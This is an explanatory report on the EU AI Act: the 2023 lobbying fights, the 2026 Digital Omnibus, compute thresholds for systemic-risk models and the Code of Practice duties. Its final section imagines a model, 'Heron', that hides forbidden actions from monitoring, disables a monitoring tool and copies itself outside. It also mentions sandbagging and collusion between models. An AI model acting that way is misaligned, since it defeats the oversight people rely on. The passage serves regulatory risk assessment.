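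In its July 2023 paper, FLI supported Article 28b but wanted the article to cover all general-purpose systems, including those that could act or plan as well as write, such as a language model that chemists had adapted to synthesise molecules. FLI also wanted developers to carry out "know-your-customer" checks, as banks already do. Developers would ask business customers how they planned to use a system, check from time to time that they were using it that way, and restrict access if they found a risk. By this time FLI was also warning that AI could help small groups develop chemical, biological and cyber weapons.

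Brakel and Uuk told legislators worried about competitiveness that investment, computing power and talent would determine how well European AI did, and that strict rules could give it a reputation for safety. They cited aviation, a heavily regulated industry in which the risk of death fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008 while traffic grew. Aviation shows that an industry can grow under strict rules, but in 2023 it was a mature business in which Europe already had a leading manufacturer.

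A proposal from RCG, a group that works on global catastrophic risks, was closer to the final law. RCG asked for a separate class of "frontier models", defined at first by the amount of computing used to train them. These models would face especially strict rules, even if they were open-source. RCG argued that treating the most powerful models separately would also ease concerns about burdening everyone else.

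### France, Germany and Italy against binding rules

By autumn 2023 the negotiators were making progress on a plan to set stricter requirements for more powerful models, which Spain supported while it held the Council's presidency. In November France, Germany and Italy turned against the plan. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) called this a U-turn made under pressure from the three countries' own AI companies, and warned that it could jeopardise the whole Act.

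The three governments set out their view in a non-paper, an informal document for discussion. Euractiv (2023) reported that they wanted "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first. According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, signing would be voluntary, but the commitments would bind companies that signed. Developers would also publish "model cards" describing their models. TechInformed reports that the paper's central argument was that the "inherent risks" come from how people apply AI systems, not from the technology.

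This argument is reasonable for discrimination in hiring, which depends heavily on how an employer uses the software, but it is weak for loss of control, because a model that tends to evade its developer's instructions may be dangerous before anyone builds a product on it. The EU could also have done little if a developer signed a code without penalties and then ignored it.

Corporate Europe Observatory blames two start-ups for the change. Mistral, in France, had only 22 employees. Its representatives met Roberto Viola, head of the Commission's digital department, about two months after the company was founded in April 2023. Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, also attended a dinner with President Emmanuel Macron. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that "the highest instance of the state" had announced a policy based on something he had said the week before.

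Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had said in 2022, while in office, "we need more regulation." In 2023 O, Airbus's chair René Obermann and the investor Jeannette zu Fürstenberg helped initiate the business leaders' letter warning that the Act would harm European competitiveness. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that France's transparency authority had barred O from lobbying former government colleagues, and that his Mistral shares had reportedly earned him €23 million.

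Between June and November 2023, the German start-up Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz. In lobbying papers that the German group LobbyControl obtained, the company argued that the law should regulate uses of AI and not the models themselves. The three governments took much the same position in their paper.

The similarity is good evidence that the start-ups helped shape the governments' position, but the governments also had their own reasons for it. The Commission's original proposal had also regulated uses of AI, so they did not need Aleph Alpha to suggest that approach. An internal memo of April 2023 shows that Germany's economy ministry wanted to make itself "visible" on AI, a subject the press was covering heavily. Even without being lobbied, France and Germany could hope that a national company would one day compete with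 OpenAI.

In February 2024, after the negotiations, Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the two companies had already been planning the deal during the talks. Several people involved in the talks had noticed that Microsoft and Google lobbied less towards the end, when Mistral was arguing their case. Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft. The timing justified the question, but Mistral had enough reasons of its own to oppose the rules.

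The non-paper prompted letters. In one, on 28 November, a group of AI experts warned the German government that it would be "a historic failure" if the Act failed because it left out foundation models.

### The compromise of December 2023

The Commission offered a compromise text that kept the tiers but weakened the duties. The Parliament and the governments reached a deal on the Act in December, after 36 hours of negotiations. The deal created the Act's two tiers, with light duties for all general-purpose models and further duties for those with systemic risk. A computing threshold would help determine which models belonged in the upper tier.

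Each side got part of what it wanted. The Parliament got binding law with fines, and the three governments got light duties for most models and a large role for a voluntary code. Their companies seemed content. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, called the Act "perfectly manageable for us", and Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, said the current version was "fine". They had good reason to be content, because GPT-4 was the only model above the threshold in early 2024, according to Corporate Europe Observatory.

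Corporate Europe Observatory considers the deal a major victory for big technology companies, because it deleted most of the duties that the Parliament had proposed, such as checks on fundamental rights. That is largely right for groups concerned about discrimination, since a biased model below the threshold can harm many people and its developer does not have to assess the risk. The deal was much better for groups concerned about catastrophe, because the models that worry them most are usually the largest, and those models kept binding duties.

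### How much did the safety groups change?

The table compares what the groups asked for with the Act as adopted. The law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces the Act's current wording in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Request | Who asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for all general-purpose AI | Future of Life Institute, 2022; AI Now Institute | Adopted, but light for most models |
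| Assessment of foreseeable misuse and new risks | Future of Life Institute, 2022 | Adopted only for models with systemic risk |
| Whistleblower protection | Future of Life Institute, 2022 | Adopted |
| Stricter tier based on computing, with no exemption for open-source models | RCG | Adopted |
| Outside assessment before release | Future of Life Institute, 2022; Brakel and Uuk, 2023 | Rejected; developers evaluate their own models |
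| Know-your-customer checks | Brakel and Uuk, 2023 | Rejected |
| No escape by ruling out high-risk uses | Brakel and Uuk, 2023 | Mostly adopted |
| Independent AI agency | Brakel and Uuk, 2023; RCG | Rejected; the AI Office is part of the Commission |

The duties on models now apply regardless of which uses the developer rules out, but a weaker version of the loophole remains elsewhere in the Act. If a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must normally supply documents and technical help, unless it has clearly said that its system is not for high-risk use.

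Some of the adopted wording resembles FLI's. In 2023 FLI proposed to define general-purpose AI by its ability to perform "a wide range of distinct" tasks, regardless of how the developer placed it on the market, and the Act's definition is very similar. But FLI said it had combined the Council's and the Parliament's texts, so the legislators may have been following their own drafts. FLI also wrote of "systemic risks to society as a whole", and the Act refers to negative effects on "society as a whole", but the EU had already used "systemic risk" in its 2022 law on online platforms.

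The order of events is better evidence than the wording that advocacy by safety groups mattered, and it is the best evidence available. Officials had drafted most of the Council's new position before anyone outside OpenAI could use ChatGPT, so ChatGPT cannot explain why the Council stopped exempting general-purpose AI. FLI was one of the few organisations offering officials ready-made articles at the time. According to NEWS.am, Politico reported that FLI had influenced some of the Act's most controversial elements. However, ALLAI, Voss and several governments were pushing in the same direction.

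ChatGPT is a better explanation for what happened in 2023. Benifei and Tudorache proposed a rule that closely described the product. FLI itself told legislators that ChatGPT's rapid spread showed how urgent regulation was. By late 2023 many voters were using ChatGPT, and the public attention probably also made it harder for France, Germany and Italy to remove the duties entirely.

The two tiers have several possible origins. RCG and some researchers whose work it cited asked for them. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 also used training computation to decide which models developers had to report. The negotiators needed a rule that would cover OpenAI and spare Mistral. A threshold did both, so they might have chosen it even if no safety group had asked for it.

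The rejected requests suggest that the advocacy groups' influence was limited. Legislators accepted ideas with wide support, such as sharing duties between developers and their business customers, but rejected outside assessment of models before release, which would have cost companies the most. They also did not adopt know-your-customer checks, although FLI said Microsoft had proposed a version and OpenAI favoured them.

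FLI and its allies probably helped to put general-purpose AI in the Act a year before most politicians had thought about it, and ChatGPT then made the subject politically important enough to stay in. Without these groups, the Act would probably still have had some rules for such models by 2024, because rights organisations wanted them too. It is less clear that the upper tier would have focused so heavily on large-scale dangers.

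The groups may have gained further influence after the negotiations. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, reports that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit have links to effective altruism, and that the movement's focus on catastrophe is gaining ground there over an approach based on human rights. These officials help decide which risks the Office investigates first, and those decisions could matter as much as a clause in the Act.

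### Pressure to loosen the Act, 2025 and 2026

In its first years the Act faced a less favourable political climate. The Commission made competitiveness a priority, and at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 von der Leyen declared Europe "open for AI and for business". That month the Commission announced it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. In March, *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* (Meyer, 2025) reported that legislators who had helped shape the Act feared the EU would weaken it under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration.

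Companies first focused on the Code of Practice. In a confidential paper in early 2025, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a "significant threat to AI innovation", according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. Companies then asked for more time. The trade association CCIA wanted the EU to delay the Act until at least 12 months after guidance, codes or technical standards were available. DigitalEurope, whose members include the largest technology companies, wanted the same for the high-risk rules. Meta asked the EU to pause implementation and enforcement of the whole Act. European chief executives added to this pressure with their letter of July 2025.

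Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) puts the digital industry's annual EU lobbying at €151 million, a third more than in 2023. It reports that Meta met far-right MEPs 38 times in the first part of the current parliamentary term, compared with once in the whole previous term. It also says the Trump administration backed the campaign for a delay.

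### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. Under the proposal, the high-risk rules would start to apply depending on when standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Many governments preferred certainty about the dates. A Council draft of 5 March 2026 had a fixed timetable, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 refines position in third draft proposal on revision of AI Act*.

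The member states' ambassadors confirmed the compromise with the Parliament on 13 May, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Two right-wing groups, the Patriots for Europe and the European Conservatives and Reformists, tabled 14 further amendments. The Council reports that the Parliament adopted none of them when it voted on 16 June.

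The final law fixed the dates at the latest ones possible: December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay matters to job applicants but has little effect on the risk that a frontier model escapes control.

The amendment did not change the duties on models with systemic risk or the rules on which models count as such. The law firm Steptoe confirms that it neither suspends nor defers the duties for general-purpose models. The only change in the chapter on general-purpose models is that the Commission can no longer approve a code of practice through a formal implementing act and instead publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. The amendment's preamble says this formality was unnecessary because codes have "limited legal effect". Providers can still rely on a code that the Commission has judged adequate.

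The AI Office already had sole charge of general-purpose models. It then became the only supervisor of most AI systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems, it can demand information, inspect business premises in the EU, make a company's promises legally binding and impose fines. National authorities still supervise AI systems in some sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, border control and courts.

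This could help with catastrophic risk, because one authority will see both the model and the product through which people use it. An AI agent that deletes a company's files may do so because of the model's tendencies, the access its developer gave it, or both. But many agents are not high-risk systems, so the Office has few duties to enforce against them beyond the rules on models and transparency. The amendment also requires that the Office receive "adequate resources", but leaves the amount to the EU's budget process.

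### Who got what they wanted from the Omnibus?

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the Commission's proposals with companies' lobbying papers. Seven of the eight main changes closely matched positions of large technology companies or their associations, according to The Good Lobby (2026). The two groups think the insurance industry's lobbying was decisive for the eighth, a looser rule on automated decisions about people.

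Only three of the eight changes concern the AI Act. Most of the others would amend data protection law, which the EU is handling in a separate proposal. The January analysis could not take account of what the Parliament and the Council did next, and the final law gives a more mixed picture:

| Subject | Industry request | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules | Start at least 12 months after standards are ready | Start when standards are ready, with latest dates | Fixed dates in 2027 and 2028 |
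| Public register of systems that providers have decided are not high-risk | Abolish this duty | Abolish it | Keep it, with fewer details |
| Use of sensitive personal data to correct bias | Allow it for all AI systems and models | Allow it where "necessary" | Allow it where "strictly necessary", with safeguards |
| Duties for general-purpose models | Pause them with the rest of the Act | No pause | No pause |

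A provider may decide that its system is harmless even though its use appears on the high-risk list, but it must then enter the system in a public register. Access Now's Daniel Leufer called the plan to end this duty "the biggest, most ridiculous loophole in the AI Act", because the public would never have learned of such decisions. The Parliament and the Council changed the plan and kept the duty.

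The Commission's defence appears in the amendment's preamble, which the Parliament and the Council also adopted. The European Union says there that the delay was justified because standards and national authorities were not ready on time, and that the changes do not reduce the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights.

The first part of this defence is sound, because a company cannot easily prove compliance if the standard does not exist and the supervisor has not started work. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would act as the contact point for market supervision, although the deadline was August 2025. The claim about protection is harder to accept, because people rejected by a biased system in 2027 will have fewer rights against its provider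 than the original Act promised.

Similar wording is also weaker evidence of influence than Corporate Europe Observatory suggests, as it was for FLI. The standards that companies complained about really were missing, and the Commission could have reached the same conclusion on its own. But the size of the lobbying campaign and the companies' privileged access make it likely that the companies affected how far the Commission went, especially on registration, where late standards don't explain what it did.

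Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory was unconvinced by von der Leyen's remarks on guardrails for AI in September 2026. He told Soares and Jahangir that the Commission had "teamed up with the tech industry to deregulate the digital rulebook". Risto Uuk of FLI thought von der Leyen was unusually direct about the dangers of advanced models, but said the EU still lacked red lines, independent evaluation of the most powerful systems and a plan for a system that cannot be shown to remain under human control.

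American pressure seems to have had less effect on the rules for models than on the general mood. Those rules fall mainly on American companies, so the Commission would have postponed them first if it had simply followed Washington's wishes. It
 postponed the high-risk rules instead, which also burden thousands of European firms, and this suggests that complaints within Europe had more influence. Late standards gave the EU a reason for that delay. A pause for the most capable models would have been much harder to justify by the time the Parliament voted in June 2026, because the Code of Practice was ready and most of the leading American developers had signed it.

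## Which models the AI Act treats as a systemic risk

The AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as a systemic risk based on what it can do or how widely it is used. In practice, the usual trigger is the amount of computing used to train it.

### The definition, clause by clause

Article 3(65) of the Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, defines systemic risk in a single sentence. It has four parts:

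- The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Article 3(64) explains that these are capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models. A danger that any old chatbot poses, such as writing spam, doesn't qualify.
- The risk must have "a significant impact on the Union market". It can do so through the models' reach, meaning how many people and businesses use them, or through the harm they cause.
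- The harm can be "actual or reasonably foreseeable", so the authorities need not wait for an accident. It may affect public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- The risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", the line of companies that runs from the model's developer through the firms that build products on it to their customers.

The last part fits a flaw that spreads from one model to hundreds of products. It fits loss of control less well, since a model that escapes from its developer's computers can do harm even if it has no customers.

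The first part compares models with one another, which is a drawback for people worried about catastrophe. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the bar for "high-impact" will rise as models improve. A model could therefore drop out of the class without losing any of its capabilities, including any ability to help someone make a dangerous pathogen.

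### Control, weapons and models that copy themselves

The preamble gives a better idea of what legislators had in mind. Its numbered paragraphs, called recitals, help courts interpret the articles but create no duties of their own. Recital 110 lists risks that "international approaches" had identified by the time the EU adopted the Act. They include:

- deliberate misuse, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent";
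- lower barriers to developing or using chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- help with finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems;
- control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure;
- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- harmful bias, disinformation and loss of privacy.

The recital also lists factors that make such risks worse, including a model's autonomy, its access to tools and how easily someone could remove its guardrails. A developer would therefore struggle to argue that loss of control falls outside the definition, even though the phrase about the value chain fits that risk poorly.

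The words "existential" and "extinction" do not appear in the Act's definition of systemic risk, in Articles 51 and 52 on classification, in recitals 110 and 111, or in Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designating a model. The largest harm that recital 110 describes is a chain reaction affecting "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community".

The Act doesn't exclude the risk of human extinction, even though it never mentions it. Extinction would plainly be a negative effect on society as a whole, and the recital's list is explicitly incomplete. The omission even helps the Commission, which only has to show that a disaster in one city is foreseeable, not that a model could kill everyone. But the Act has no higher class for threats to all of humanity. A provider whose model might permanently escape human control comes under the same articles as one whose model might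 help criminals attack hospitals. Because the harm must be reasonably foreseeable, a provider could also argue in court that a particular extinction scenario is speculation.

### From notification to classification

Only a general-purpose model can be classed as a systemic risk. Under the Commission's rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The rule has exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that only transcribes speech or only plays chess is too narrow to count, even if its training used ten times the threshold.

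Article 51 then offers two routes into the systemic-risk class. A model enters if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes high-impact capabilities once training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the rule of thumb for general-purpose models. From there the procedure runs as follows:

1. The provider estimates the total before the main training run begins. It can do this because companies have to reserve computing power well in advance.
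2. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ FLOP, the provider notifies the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure and how it worked it out. If the estimate is lower, it has to keep watching the total, because later training can push the model over the line.
3. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It can submit benchmark scores, forecasts of the model's abilities and details of its design.
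4. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument and gives reasons. Before a rejection, it must send the provider a draft and let it respond.

The provider's duties apply while the Commission considers its argument. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

A provider cannot escape classification by pointing to its safeguards. The Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing. This is sensible, because otherwise a company could cite its safeguards to avoid the checks on whether they work.

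Lawyers disagree about whether high-impact capabilities are enough to classify a model as a systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that they are not, and that a model must also pose a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. The Commission classifies a model as soon as it has the capabilities and leaves the provider to contest the classification. The Commission's reading is closer to the wording of Article 51, which requires a model to meet only one of its two conditions. It also puts the burden of proof on the provider, which knows the model best.

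### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can designate a model that is below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. It must take account of seven criteria in Annex XIII, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*:

- the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model;
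- the quality or size of the training data;
- the computing used in training, or a stand-in such as its cost or energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as an example;
- test results, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its reach, which the law presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
- the number of registered end users.

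The criteria on reach could bring in a widely used model that is not especially dangerous, and the mention of biological sequences could bring in a specialised model with few users. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes including ESM3, a model that generates proteins. Training it took about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. The proposal is weakest on whether ESM3 counts as general-purpose, because proteins are not among the outputs in the Commission's rule of thumb. Biological design tools may be dangerous because they are so good at one thing, and the Act's chapter on general-purpose models handles that kind of danger badly.

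Under Article 52, the provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model as required, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the provider. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of all models with systemic risk, though it may protect trade secrets.

### A worked example

For most large language models, a short formula in the guidelines gives a good estimate of training compute:

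training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. The 6 comes from the roughly two operations per parameter that the computer performs on each token to make a prediction, plus about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 380% |
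| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 63% |

The AI Act presumes that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B poses a systemic risk, but does not presume this of the smaller Llama 3 70B. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training the larger model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and that the smaller one fell just under the Act's compute threshold. Meta trained both on similar amounts of text, so the difference in compute comes almost entirely from their size. The smaller model would have crossed the threshold if Meta had trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

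Providers can instead multiply the number of chips by the hours they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Either way, the Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. An error of that size would not change the result for either model here, but a provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

### Which computing counts

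The estimate should cover everything that contributes to the model's capabilities before release. The guidelines do not bind providers or the EU's courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

| Providers must count | Providers need not count |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples they discard | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
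| Training any existing models whose parameters they merge into the new one | Training a parent model that the new one learns from |
| | Training helper models, such as those that score answers |
| | Experiments that only teach the researchers something |

If a company generates 100 practice answers and trains the model on the best ten, it must count the computing for all 100. The count excludes safety tests, which is wise because a developer near the threshold would otherwise have a reason to test less. It also excludes the parent model, which is harder to defend because much of the new model's ability may come from it.

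### When someone who changes a model becomes its provider

The Commission treats a company that adapts somebody else's model as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the change took more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For the 405-billion-parameter model, that is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than the threshold. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the threshold (3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP) instead.

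The Commission concedes that few modifications are currently that large. A company whose changes to a systemic-risk model exceed the threshold must notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties. A company that modifies an ordinary model only has to meet obligations for its own changes, for example by documenting the data it added.

This test protects small firms but is a poor measure of danger. Removing the safeguards from a downloadable model may take very little computing power and could make it much more dangerous. Since the one-third threshold is only indicative, the Commission could still treat the person who removed them as a provider, but it would have to justify that decision without a numerical threshold.

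If a developer has clearly ruled out any use of its model in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the provider and takes on the developer's duties, even if it hasn't changed the model.

### Is computing power a good test?

Compute is a stand-in for a model's capabilities, and Recital 111 calls it one of several "relevant approximations". *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that it is the best first filter available. Compute tends to rise with a model's capabilities and risks, developers can estimate it early, and outsiders can in principle check it. No benchmark can give a regulator notice before the model exists. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) notes that a high threshold also leaves universities and small companies alone, and recommends using compute to decide which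 models deserve a closer look, not to measure how harmful a model is.

The oldest objection to the threshold is that algorithms improve. As developers learn to train more efficiently, a model below the threshold can match older ones above it. Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, is a likely example. Epoch AI estimated its training compute from its benchmark scores at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the real figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, so it performed like a model above the threshold. Such estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so one case is weak evidence, but the Act addresses this problem in recital 111, which calls for adjusting the threshold over time.

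A newer difficulty is that many models now improve their answers by using more computing when they are run, either reasoning at length or trying a problem repeatedly. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once, but only 10²⁴ in one that can work on the answer for longer. The EU's threshold ignores this later computing, as did the American reporting rule of 2023, since revoked. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that many techniques for using the extra computing stopped helping beyond a certain point, though laboratories were quickly finding better ones. It suggests a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning.

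Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger one's outputs, weakens the test further. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) describes how to do this with the least computing. Because the guidelines don't count the computing used to train the stronger model, a company can transfer much of a very large model's ability to a small one that stays below the threshold.

The Act's underlying test for systemic risk is capability, so a small model that matched the most advanced ones would still qualify. But under the guidelines, only the compute figures trigger notification until the Commission adopts other benchmarks. The provider of such a model would therefore have no duty to report it, and the AI Office would have to find the model on its own.

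Critics and defenders of the threshold disagree less than they appear to, since both want evaluations to supplement it. Ansari also concludes that the threshold is useful for initial screening but insufficient alone. The sensible course is to keep it as an early warning and add the capability benchmarks that the Act already provides for.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that applying the AI Act's compute threshold depends on the companies' own figures. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a set of studies for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues discuss three ways to check those figures: comparing different ways of measuring the same training run, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters.

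### How many models are above the line, and whether to move it

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that might have been. The list contains few models from after the middle of 2025, so the true number in December 2026 is certainly higher. The list covers the whole world, and some of the models may never have been on sale in the EU. In April, Luca Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the coming months.

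*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany want a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision. The technology lobby group CCIA complained that the Digital Omnibus did not raise the "outdated" threshold (Euronews, 2025). The Commission preferred to leave the threshold out of that package because it can change the number without a new law.

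The Commission has moved slowly so far. An internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but ranked new criteria for systemic risk lower, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April the Commission had still not committed to a change, and the Omnibus left the threshold as it was. That ranking is unfortunate, because new criteria would do more than a new threshold to catch efficient models.

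The higher threshold most often discussed is 10²⁶ FLOP. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025), Epoch AI projected that about ten models would be above it by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030, so even this threshold would need regular revision. Epoch AI lists 33 models and gives numerical estimates for 25 of them, of which only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 are above 10²⁶. The other 23, including both of Mistral's, would have lost their automatic classification under the higher threshold, which helps to explain France's interest in the change.

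Many of those 23 models are no longer among the most advanced, and supervising them would waste the AI Office's time. Raising the threshold would exempt them, but it would also exempt a new, efficient model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which could be far more capable. Keeping the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP and letting providers of outdated models argue for an exemption creates more paperwork for providers and the AI Office. But the duties then apply to any model above the threshold that nobody has examined yet.

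## What developers of those models must do

Article 55 of the AI Act gives the provider of a model with systemic risk four duties, on top of the rules on documentation and copyright that apply to all general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the article. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
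- assess and reduce the systemic risks that could come from developing, selling or using it;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model, and the computers that hold it, against theft and other attacks.

The article does not state how long a test should last, how much risk is too much or how many days make a delay "undue". The Code of Practice fills in this detail. The OECD's *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026) calls it a "co-regulatory instrument", which turns the Act's duties into specific measures. The Code can be updated faster than the Act, which is an advantage because testing methods change faster than the EU can usually amend a law. The Code was also part of the December 2023 bargain with France, Germany and Italy.

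### What a signature changes

A provider that refuses to sign the Code still has all four duties. Signing changes how it proves that it meets them. The Commission and the AI Board have judged the Code an adequate way to prove this, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

When the AI Office supervises signatories, it mainly checks whether they follow the Code. Providers that haven't signed must explain their own measures, for instance by comparing them with the Code's and giving reasons for any gaps. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

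The AI Office could in principle decide that a company had signed the Code, kept to it and still broken the law, though this would be awkward after the Commission had called the Code adequate. Under Article 55, only harmonised standards, which are official European technical standards, give a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume a company complies if it follows them. Providers can rely on a code only until such a standard appears. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* therefore overstates the benefit of signing when it says the Code gives this presumption. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, state that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

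Companies can sign some chapters of the Code and not others, and can withdraw at any time. The AI Office also promised to treat new signatories as acting in good faith if they needed time to put everything in place. It said this was because the Code had only recently been published, but that reason is weaker now that the Code is almost a year and a half old.

### The four risks that signatories must always assess

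The Code has three chapters. Only the one on safety and security concerns models with systemic risk, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces it in full. It names four risks that a signatory must assess for every such model:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** the model makes attacks or accidents easier, or makes them worse.
- **Loss of control:** people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
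- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by finding weaknesses in software automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps somebody distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

The Code also lists possible sources of loss of control, including models that deceive, replicate themselves, resist having their goals changed, or create or improve other AI on their own. The last of these matters more now that AI companies use their models to build the next ones.

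Signatories must also look for other systemic risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include discrimination, damage to democratic processes and the concentration of power. A company must treat the four risks above as systemic, but it decides whether each of these other risks is systemic for its model. If it decides that one is not, the remaining steps do not apply to that risk.

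### An imagined model, from framework to release

Suppose a company is training a model called Heron, which will pass the Act's computing threshold. The company has signed the Code, and Heron will turn out to be good at hiding what it does.

The company first needs a written Safety and Security Framework that explains how it manages systemic risk. It must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about Heron, and at least two weeks before release. It must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

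The most important part of the framework is a set of risk tiers. For each of the four risks, the tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must lie beyond the model's current abilities. The company also has to describe the safeguards that each tier calls for and estimate when it will reach the next one. For loss of control, Heron's developer chooses these:

| Tier | What the model can do |
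|---|---|
| 1 | Work alone for a day, but rarely get a forbidden action past the company's monitoring |
| 2 | Hide a forbidden action from the monitoring in at least 10% of test runs |
| 3 | Copy itself to an outside computer and keep running there |

The company decides that it will not release a model at tier 2. It could have set the line at 5% or at 20%. The Code requires a justification for the tiers but supplies no numbers, so the developer's own judgement counts most here. There is little science to guide that judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in a November update on risk management, found no clear methods for defining acceptable levels of risk or for linking a model's capabilities to those levels.

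Setting a risk threshold before the test results come in is still useful, because a company that later changes the threshold must record the change and the reason in a changelog that the AI Office can read.

**Identifying the risks.** Loss of control is on the compulsory list, so the company must write scenarios of how it could lead to harm. In one, Heron is working as a coding agent and switches off a monitoring tool that is slowing it down. The company decides how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, and it probably won't test for anything it fails to imagine. The Code lists collusion between AI models as a possible source of risk, which partly answers Fortunato's complaint that regulators examine models one at a time.

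**Analysis.** The company gathers outside information, tests the model, works out how the harm could unfold and estimates its probability and severity. The tests must be at least state of the art. Testers must give Heron the kinds of tools customers would give it and do what they can to stop it from deliberately underperforming.

In 200 runs, Heron hides a forbidden action 16 times, or 8%. That is below the line, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 13%. The company must also estimate the overall risk, and the Code lets it use words such as "moderate", which make the estimate hard for anyone else to check.

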